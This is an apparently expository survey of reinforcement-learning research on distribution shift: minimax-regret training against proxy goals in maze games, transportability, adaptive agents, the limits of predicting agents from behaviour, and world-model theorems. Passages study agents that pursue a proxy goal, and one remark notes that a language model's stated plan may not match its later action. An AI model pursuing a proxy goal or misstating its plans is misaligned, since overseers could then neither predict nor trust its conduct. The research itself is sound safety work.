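The paper assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, so one policy can be optimal on all of them and the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of this minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every level. Its return is within ε of the best for any mixture of levels, and the guarantee no longer depends on α or β.

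Maximizing the worst-case return, as in invariant policy learning, would not give this guarantee. If one maze has no path to the cheese, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so all policies score the same. Regret avoids this problem because even the best policy earns nothing in that maze, so every policy has zero regret there.

The guarantee covers only levels on which developers can train, and it requires the reward to be correct there. It also weakens when the agent can't see the level. Suppose the two-cue agent doesn't know the marker's reliability, which may be anything from 0.5 to 0.95. Its largest regret is 0.15(1 − λ) at the upper end and 0.3λ at the lower end. The two are equal, and their maximum is smallest, when λ is 1/3. The training objectives then lead to different policies:

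| Training objective | λ | Return if q = 0.95 | Return if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest return at q = 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Highest worst-case return | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 1/3 | 0.85 | 0.7 |

If the marker is useless, the minimax-regret agent earns 0.1 less than it could have by ignoring the marker. This matches the paper's bound for agents that can't observe the level, which adds a term for regret that no single policy can avoid.

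### How well minimax regret works in practice

The paper tests these ideas in three maze games. The cheese is usually in the corner in one game and on a dish in another. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and the proxy goal is to collect keys for their own sake. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranges from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with additional runs at zero and 100 per cent.

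With domain randomization, agents pursued the proxy goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of training in the corner and key games, and about 1 per cent in the dish game. (In the dish game, the researchers repeated the dish's position in six input channels to make the proxy more tempting.)

The paper compares this with two adversarial methods. Prioritized level replay stores levels on which the agent had high regret and trains on them again, while ACCEL also randomly edits the stored levels. In the corner game, both methods produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The adversary had selected those levels much more often.

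Both methods have to estimate regret, which requires knowing the best possible return on a level. Some runs computed this exactly with a path-finding algorithm, and others used the highest return the agent had achieved on that level so far. With exact values, ACCEL prevented the agent from pursuing the proxy goal in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels. When the share was zero, it succeeded only if its edits could create such levels.

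ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in the key game when it used estimated values. Distinguishing levels in that game have many keys and few chests, so the agent rarely achieves a high return on them by chance. Its best return so far is therefore below the best possible return, which makes the estimated regret too low, and the adversary passes over the levels that would have helped. This failure matters more for applications than ACCEL's success with exact values, because exact values are available in a small maze but not in most realistic tasks.

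### The level as a variable in the diagram

In a selection diagram, the level is a variable with arrows into the initial state and the transitions, and a proxy-distinguishing shift is a single selection node that points at the level. This is an easy case for transportability theory. The level plays the same part as age in the Los Angeles trial, so the return of a frozen policy follows by reweighting:

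E*[return; π] = (1 − β) × (return on non-distinguishing levels) + β × (return on distinguishing levels)

(This assumes that only the balance between the two kinds changes, and not the mixture within each kind.)

Suppose a mouse that heads for the corner earns 1 on non-distinguishing levels and 0.1 on distinguishing ones. If 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing, its average return in training is 0.991. If all deployment levels are distinguishing, the formula gives 0.1. Developers could have predicted this drop from the training logs by sorting the levels by the position of the cheese, provided that some training levels had the cheese outside the corner. The return is therefore transportable even though the policy is bad. Developers can use the formula to predict the poor return before release, but it doesn't improve the policy. Training with minimax regret changes the policy itself.

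The selection node also contains no information about goals. The diagram would look the same if the deployment mazes had more walls but the cheese always stayed in the corner. To call a shift proxy-distinguishing, someone has to name a true goal and a proxy and work out where they lead to different behavior.

### Learning what to do when a mechanism varies

Ignoring an input helps only if the agent can do without it. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* tests standard algorithms in a grid world where, under one shift, obstacles that stood still in training move one cell at every step. The marked mechanism is then the transition, and no choice of inputs makes it irrelevant, so the agent has to learn how to act under each version of the transition.

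*AdaRL* (2021) is an early method of this kind. It learns a compact model from several training environments, with some parts shared by all of them and others specific to each. The specific parts, called change factors, are numbers that describe how an environment's transition, observation or reward mechanism differs from the rest. The policy takes these numbers as an extra input, so in deployment the method only has to estimate them from a small amount of new data, without training the policy further.

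For the two-cue agent, the change factor is the marker's reliability, q. If q is 0.95 in half of all deployments and 0.5 in the other half, an agent given q can follow the marker in the first half and the sensor in the second, and earn an average of (0.95 + 0.8)/2 = 0.875. The best policy without access to q earns 0.8.

The agent can estimate q by counting how often the two cues agree. The expected count in 100 rounds is 77 if the marker is good and 50 if it is useless. If the agent judges the marker good when it counts 64 or more agreements, it will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time in either case. But a failed sensor lowers the agreement rate just as a useless marker does, and the agent would then switch to the broken sensor. An adaptive policy can therefore do worse than a fixed one if its model attributes a change to the wrong mechanism.

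In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), the agent keeps a probability for each combination of state and environment instead of a single estimate. (A POMDP is a decision process whose state the agent can't fully observe.) Let b be the agent's probability that the marker is 95 per cent reliable rather than useless. Following the marker has an expected reward of 0.5 + 0.45b and following the sensor has an expected reward of 0.8, so the agent should follow the marker if b is above 2/3. Plotted against b, the best achievable reward forms two straight lines that meet at 2/3. The paper proves that when the environment is unknown, the value of acting optimally over any fixed number of steps still has this piecewise linear and convex shape, so existing planning methods that rely on it still apply.

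Both approaches depend on the range of environments that the developers considered. *AdaRL* leaves data from outside that range to future work. An agent whose beliefs cover only reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.5 cannot represent a marker that is right 5 per cent of the time. With such a marker, the cues would agree in only 23 per cent of rounds, which is closer to the rate for a useless marker than to the rate for a 0.95 marker. The agent would therefore follow the sensor and earn 0.8, although going where the marker doesn't point would earn 0.95.

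## Can an observer predict what the agent will do after a shift?

An agent that adapts to a new environment can be harder to predict than one that doesn't. Developers can run a frozen policy on a given input to see what it will do. If an agent works out a new policy when it learns of a shift, its action also depends on what it expects the shift to change, and nobody has yet seen it act in the new environment.

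Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can infer about such an agent without inspecting its program, using only training records of the situations it faced, its decisions and their results.

### What the observer assumes

The calculation rests on three assumptions:

- The agent has an internal causal model and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility in that model.
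- The model is right about the effects of the agent's decisions in training. For every decision d, it gives the recorded variables the same joint distribution under do(d) as the real training environment does. Bellot and colleagues call this grounding.
- The agent learns of the shift and applies it to its model before choosing.

The records include the utility, which lies between 0 and 1. The internal model is only a mathematical description that fits the agent's choices, so the agent need not contain anything that looks like a causal graph. A grounded model can also have the wrong causal mechanisms even if it predicts every result in training correctly.

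An agent is weakly predictable in a given situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, meaning that no internal model that fits the records makes that decision the best one. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. With only two decisions, the definitions are equivalent.

### Two internal models that fit the same records

The main example is a medical agent that chooses between two treatments, decision 0 and decision 1. The outcome Y is 1 if the treatment succeeds. It also depends on blood pressure, which the variable Z records as 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient:

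| Type | Z in training | Y after decision 0 | Y after decision 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The records show only how often each combination of Z and Y follows each decision, not a patient's type. Decision 1 succeeds in 60 per cent of patients and decision 0 in 40 per cent. Among patients with Z = 1, decision 1 always succeeds and decision 0 succeeds half the time.

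Now suppose the agent will treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for everyone. Decision 1 looks like the obvious choice, but types 2, 3 and 5 never had Z = 1 in training, so the records don't show how they would respond. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fill this gap differently:

| Outcome under do(Z = 1) | First model, decision 0 | First model, decision 1 | Second model, decision 0 | Second model, decision 1 |
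|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Type 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Type 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected utility | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The models agree on types 1 and 4, whose responses at Z = 1 appear in the records, and they produce identical training data. But after the shift, an agent with the first model would choose decision 1, and an agent with the second would choose decision 0. An observer who has only the records can't tell which model the agent has.

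### Limits on the preference gap

The preference gap is the expected utility of one decision minus that of another, as the agent's model gives them after the shift. An observer can limit it with the bounds of Manski and Robins, applied here to Z. If P_d(z, y) is the training probability of z and y under do(d), then

P_d(Z = 1, Y = 1) ≤ expected utility of d ≤ P_d(Z = 1, Y = 1) + 1 − P_d(Z = 1)

In the example, 60 per cent of patients had Z = 0, which leaves wide intervals. The expected utility of decision 0 is between 0.2 and 0.8, and that of decision 1 is between 0.4 and 1. The smallest possible preference gaps are therefore

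decision 1 over decision 0: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

decision 0 over decision 1: 0.2 − 1 = −0.8

The observer could rule out decision 0 only if the first number were above zero, which would mean that decision 1 was better in every model, and could rule out decision 1 only if the second number were above zero. Both are negative, so the agent is not even weakly predictable. The records still provide some information, since without them both numbers would be −1.

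Theorem 1 generalizes this to any known intervention that sets variables to fixed values. The observer can rule out a decision if and only if some other decision's lower limit is above its upper limit. When that condition fails, Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit the records and disagree about which decision is better. The agent is strongly predictable if one decision's lower limit is above the upper limits of all the others. (The paper's brief remark on this case reverses the roles, and with three or more decisions its condition picks out the worst decision instead of the best.)

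Whether an observer can predict the agent's decision depends heavily on how common the new situation was in training. Suppose the success rates among patients with Z = 1 stay the same, but a share p of training patients had that value. The lower limit for decision 1 is then p, and the upper limit for decision 0 is 0.5p + 1 − p. The first exceeds the second when p is above two-thirds. At p = 0.9, decision 1 is better by at least 0.35 in every model that fits, so an agent that meets the assumptions will choose it.

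The limits become wider if the agent also sees something about the patient that the intervention might have changed, such as a test result c. The full formula in Theorem 1 divides both limits by P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z), because any patient whose Z changed might now have that result. If half the patients with Z = 1 have result c, and the success rates are the same for them, the guaranteed gap at p = 0.9 falls from 0.35 to

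0.45/0.55 − 0.325/0.55 ≈ 0.23

The agent has fewer relevant records for this narrower situation, but the number of patients whose response is unknown has not changed.

### Training under part of the intervention

Theorem 2 covers an agent that trained in several environments, some of which already had part of the deployment intervention in place. Suppose that deployment sets two variables to 1, and that each was 1 in 80 per cent of ordinary training cases, independently of the other. Both were 1 in 64 per cent of those cases, so the interval for each decision's expected utility has width 0.36. Now suppose the agent also trained in an environment where one of the variables was always 1 and the other was still 1 in 80 per cent of cases. Both were therefore 1 in 80 per cent of cases there, which narrows the interval to 0.2.

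The observer can take the best lower limit for one decision from one environment and the best upper limit for the other decision from another. Bellot and colleagues prove that the result is never less informative than the limits from ordinary training alone. Unlike training on several values of a marker's reliability, this approach requires a training environment to hold a variable at exactly the value it will have in deployment.

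### A change that nobody specifies

In practice, developers may be able to tell an agent only that something has changed. For example, they might know that a new hospital's patients differ in blood pressure, but not how they differ. By Theorem 3, the observer then cannot rule out any decision, whatever the records contain, and the preference gap can be anything from −1 to 1.

For example, suppose the change gives every patient the opposite value of Z from the one they would have had in training. The records don't show how any patient responds at that new value. In one internal model, every patient could therefore recover after decision 0 and none after decision 1, while in another the reverse could happen. Both models fit the training records perfectly, so an agent told only that the mechanism of Z has changed might expect either result.

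This theorem closely resembles the case of a selection node without deployment data, although Bellot and colleagues don't relate it to selection diagrams. In the two-cue example, such a node leaves the marker's reliability, q, unknown, so an adaptive agent told only that the marker has changed must assume a value for q. It will follow the marker if it expects q to be high enough, but if it expects q to be low enough, it will go the other way even when the sensor agrees with the marker. Since the observer doesn't know what the agent expects, they can't rule out left or right for any pair of cues.

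Theorem 3 differs from the lack of a transport formula in that it concerns uncertainty about what the agent will do, rather than what the environment will return. The theorem also does not use a causal graph, which can sometimes make the agent's choice predictable. If blood pressure and outcome share no hidden cause in the medical example, and the agent's model includes this fact, the success rates for each value of Z carry over to the new population. At Z = 1 they are 1 for decision 1 and 1/2 for decision 0, and at Z = 0 they are 1/3 for both. Decision 1 is therefore better by half of P*(Z = 1), so the observer can predict the choice for any new population that includes some patients with Z = 1, without data from that population.

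### Adding data on the new population

Hospitals often know their patients' characteristics before they know how well a treatment works there. Theorem 4 applies when the agent sees the changed variables and has learned their distribution in deployment. Suppose 90 per cent of patients at the new hospital have Z = 1, compared with 40 per cent in training. For a patient with Z = 1, the gap in favor of decision 1 is at least

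1 − [2 − P_1(Z = 1, Y = 1) − P_0(Z = 1, Y = 0)] / P*(Z = 1) = 1 − 1.4/0.9 ≈ −0.56

The paper gives this as −0.55. The limit for decision 0 over decision 1 is −1, so again neither can be ruled out.

The data help because they restrict who can be in the group with Z = 1. If that group is 90 per cent of all patients, it must include most patients of nearly every type, so after the change it can't consist only of patients who respond badly to decision 1. As the share approaches 100 per cent, the limits approach the −0.4 and −0.8 of the known intervention. At 70 per cent or below, the formula gives only −1, which is uninformative. Unlike the first theorem, Theorem 4 gives only a sufficient condition, so an agent may be predictable even when the formula doesn't show it.

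### Weaker assumptions about the agent

Real agents may not meet the three assumptions exactly. Bellot and colleagues relax them one at a time and recalculate the limits for the known intervention.

| Assumption | Decision 1 over decision 0 | Decision 0 over decision 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Probabilities in the agent's model may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Agent pursues a proxy for Y, with α = 0.9 | −0.64 | −0.82 |

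In the second row, the error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Bellot and colleagues found these values by trying random distributions close to the true one, a method that can miss the worst case. Lowering each relevant probability by the full 0.1 gives −0.6 and −0.9.

The third row matters most for an agent that may have learned a proxy goal. Suppose the agent values its own notion of a patient's health, Y′, rather than the recorded outcome Y. The observer doesn't know Y′, but assumes that when Y is 1 in training, Y′ is also 1 with probability at least α. Decision 1 then has an expected proxy utility of at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Decision 0's expected proxy utility could be as high as 1, because the assumption doesn't limit how often Y′ is 1 when the treatment fails. The difference between decision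 1 and decision 0 could therefore be as low as 0.36 − 1 = −0.64.

This assumption alone can never rule out a decision, because the limit is α times a probability, minus 1, which can't be above zero. The observer also needs to know that the proxy is rarely satisfied when the real goal isn't. In the version where 90 per cent of patients had Z = 1, suppose that Y′ is 1 in at least 90 per cent of successes and at most 10 per cent of failures. Decision 1 then has a proxy utility of at least 0.81 and decision 0 at most 0.595, so the observer can rule out decision 0 without knowing exactly what the agent is pursuing.

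A further relaxation allows for an agent that notices only large differences in utility. The observer must then show that one decision is better by more than a margin λ. In the same example, an agent that ignores differences below 0.4 would no longer be predictable even if it pursued Y itself, because the guaranteed gap is only 0.35.

Some of the agent's beliefs are even harder to infer than its choices. Bellot and colleagues consider a belief about fairness: whether a patient would have had the same outcome if they had belonged to a different group. Whatever the agent does in training, the possible values of this difference always cover an interval of width 1, so its behavior can't show that it considers its decisions fair or nearly fair. Beliefs about harm are partly inferable. The probability that a patient fails under one decision but would have succeeded under another is at least the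 difference between the two success rates. (The paper's printed bounds are for the probability that both decisions succeed, which appears to be a slip.)

An observer could also ask the agent what it would do, but the paper doesn't use such answers because a language model's stated plan may not match its later action. The limits also assume unlimited data and a system without feedback. The theorems concern single decisions, so they don't directly cover a robot whose first move changes what it sees next.

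### Do robust agents need a causal model?

The predictions above assume that the agent has an internal causal model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives a reason to expect one in agents with low regret under many shifts.

"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that if an agent has zero regret under a large enough set of shifts, an observer can use its policies to reconstruct the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence its utility. If the agent has a small regret, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out a good policy for each shift.

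The method looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that in the two-cue example someone reverses the marker with probability p and tells the agent so. If the marker was right with probability q before, it is now right with probability

(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)

When the cues disagree, an optimal agent follows the marker only if the marker's reliability is above the sensor's, which is 0.8. With q = 0.95, the agent switches to the sensor at p = 1/6. An observer who knows the sensor's reliability can set the two reliabilities equal at p = 1/6 and solve for q, recovering 0.95 from the agent's choices alone. The observer can recover the sensor's reliability in a similar way using other mixtures of interventions.

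If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.03, it can switch at any p from 0.133 to 0.2, so the observer's estimate of q could be anything from 0.91 to 1.

The result has demanding conditions. The agent must do well under every "local" intervention and every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the values of the others. The observer must know the utility function. The best policy must differ between some environments, since otherwise the agent could succeed with one rule. The theorem also excludes a negligible set of finely tuned environments, such as those where a variable affects the spread of the utility but not its average.

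The agent may choose a separate policy for each shift, which matters most for deployment. Richens and Everitt write the policy as π(d | inputs, σ), where σ describes the shift. They regard this as the easier case, because an agent that does well without being told of the shift could do equally well by ignoring the description. An agent that isn't told of the shift therefore needs to know at least as much as one that is.

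Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the variables on which its utility depends. This holds in the two-cue example, where choosing a side doesn't move the prize, but not for a warehouse robot or most other reinforcement learning agents. They expected the result to extend to such agents, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* cites later work that extends it.

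Transportability theory does not establish the same conclusion. It determines which causal assumptions an analyst needs when all the available assumptions are causal, but a neural network might generalize for other reasons, such as a built-in preference for simple functions. Richens and Everitt's proof applies however the agent learned, so it also limits what training can achieve. Suppose an agent learns to diagnose a disease from a fever, using only data on how often the two occur together. The disease might cause the fever, or the fever might make people vulnerable to the disease. If patients start taking a drug that lowers fever, the right diagnosis depends on which is true. No training method can produce an agent that handles this shift well unless something besides the joint frequencies shows which one causes the other.

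### Recovering transitions from goals and optimal actions

An agent can also vary its policy with its goal while the environment stays the same. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that receive a goal as an input, such as reaching one state and then another. The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees the current one, every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of parts the agent has to complete in sequence. The failure rate, δ, is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible chance.

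From such an agent's choices, an observer can estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The observer offers the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways and sees which it attempts. For example, a robot might have to commit at the start to one of two ways of meeting the goal: slipping at most k times in 100 attempts at a maneuver, or slipping more than k times. The value of k at which it changes its choice indicates how often it slips.

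The bound is weak for rare events. For a robot that slips with probability 0.02 and can get up again, the bound allows an error of up to 0.03 when goals have depth 50 and the failure rate is 0.1. That error is larger than the slip probability. At depth 5,000, the error is at most 0.003. If an agent pursues only immediate results, its choices place no useful limit on the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or choose at random, and shows that goals with two alternatives are enough.

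The agent must also be competent across the goals that the observer uses. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) constructs, for an agent that is competent only in some parts of its environment, false transition probabilities under which the same policy still appears competent. An observer who assumed general competence could infer these false probabilities and have no sign of the error.

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward, not a sequence of goals, to specify what the agent should achieve. In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) asks what an observer could learn from the optimal actions for every possible reward of a given kind. The answer varies with what the reward can depend on.

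Take a delivery robot that is either charged or low on battery after each trip. In these invented models, the probability that it ends a trip charged depends only on the route:

| Route | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Long | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, no choice of reward can distinguish these models. In both, the short route raises the chance of being charged by 0.3, and only this difference affects which route is better. The second model adds 0.3 to both probabilities, which changes the value of both routes by the same amount.

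A reward that also depends on the next state can distinguish the two models. Suppose the long route gives a reward of 1 if the robot arrives charged, and the short route always gives 0.4. The long route's expected reward is 0.2 in the first model and 0.5 in the second, so the short route is best in the first and the long route in the second. If the reward depends only on the current state, the observer learns even less, only that the short route leads to a charged battery more often than the long one.

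Batra proves more generally that when rewards depend on transitions, the optimal actions determine the transition probabilities at every state where the agent has at least two actions. When rewards depend only on states and actions, many different sets of transition probabilities give identical optimal actions. With n states, m actions in each state and all probabilities positive, these sets form a family with n(n − 1) dimensions, while the space of all possible environments has mn(n − 1). The share of dimensions left undetermined is therefore 1/m, which shrinks as the number of actions grows but never reaches zero.

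These results concern one fixed set of transition probabilities. Even an observer who estimated those probabilities perfectly couldn't tell from them which mechanism a shift will alter, or whether two mechanisms share a hidden cause. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires the agent to succeed when mechanisms change. In their setting, knowing the optimal policies for every shift is also enough to work out the optimal policies for every other utility function.

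### When the policy does not choose again

Bellot and colleagues' predictions depend on the agent choosing again after it learns of the shift. The frozen marker-following policy has only two inputs, the sensor reading and the marker, so it cannot receive the information that the marker has become useless. An observer who treated it as an informed maximizer of expected utility would wrongly predict that it follows the sensor.

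The observer may not be able to detect this mistake from training records. Apart from exploration, an agent with a perfect causal model and a policy with no model both follow the marker in training, and their behavior differs only after the shift.

An agent with frozen parameters may still be able to choose again after a shift. A language model can receive a description of the shift in its instructions, which are part of its input. A planner of the kind described in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* can apply a specified shift to its causal model and calculate a new plan. The theory might fit either system, but it does not fit a reactive policy that maps camera images to steering commands and has no input that could carry information about the shift.

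Developers can test which case they have. In the two-cue example, they could announce a different reliability for the marker in each trial and record what the agent does. An informed maximizer should change sides at an announced reliability of 0.8 when the cues disagree, and at 0.2 when they agree. If the agent changes at 0.7 when the cues disagree, its model gives the sensor a reliability of 0.7, so the agent isn't grounded. If its actions never depend on the announcement, the developers should treat it as a reactive policy and predict its actions by running it.

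The theorems about world models don't remove the need for this test. A policy that ignores announcements can't have low regret across many shifts unless its other inputs reveal the shifts. Even the minimax-regret policy for the two-cue agent can have a regret of 0.1, so Richens and Everitt's theorem gives little reason to expect an agent with such a policy to have an accurate causal model. An agent that handles many goals must encode the transition probabilities of its training environment, but only in the sense that an observer could extract them from its choices. The agent might still act as before when told that those probabilities have changed.

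A policy trained for a single reward encodes much less. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an observer who treats all transition probabilities as equally likely and then learns which policy is optimal for one reward. If there are n states and m actions, the observer gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits, enough to rule out all but about one in a million of the possible environments. But describing such an environment takes 360 independent probabilities, and the policy does not determine any of them exactly.
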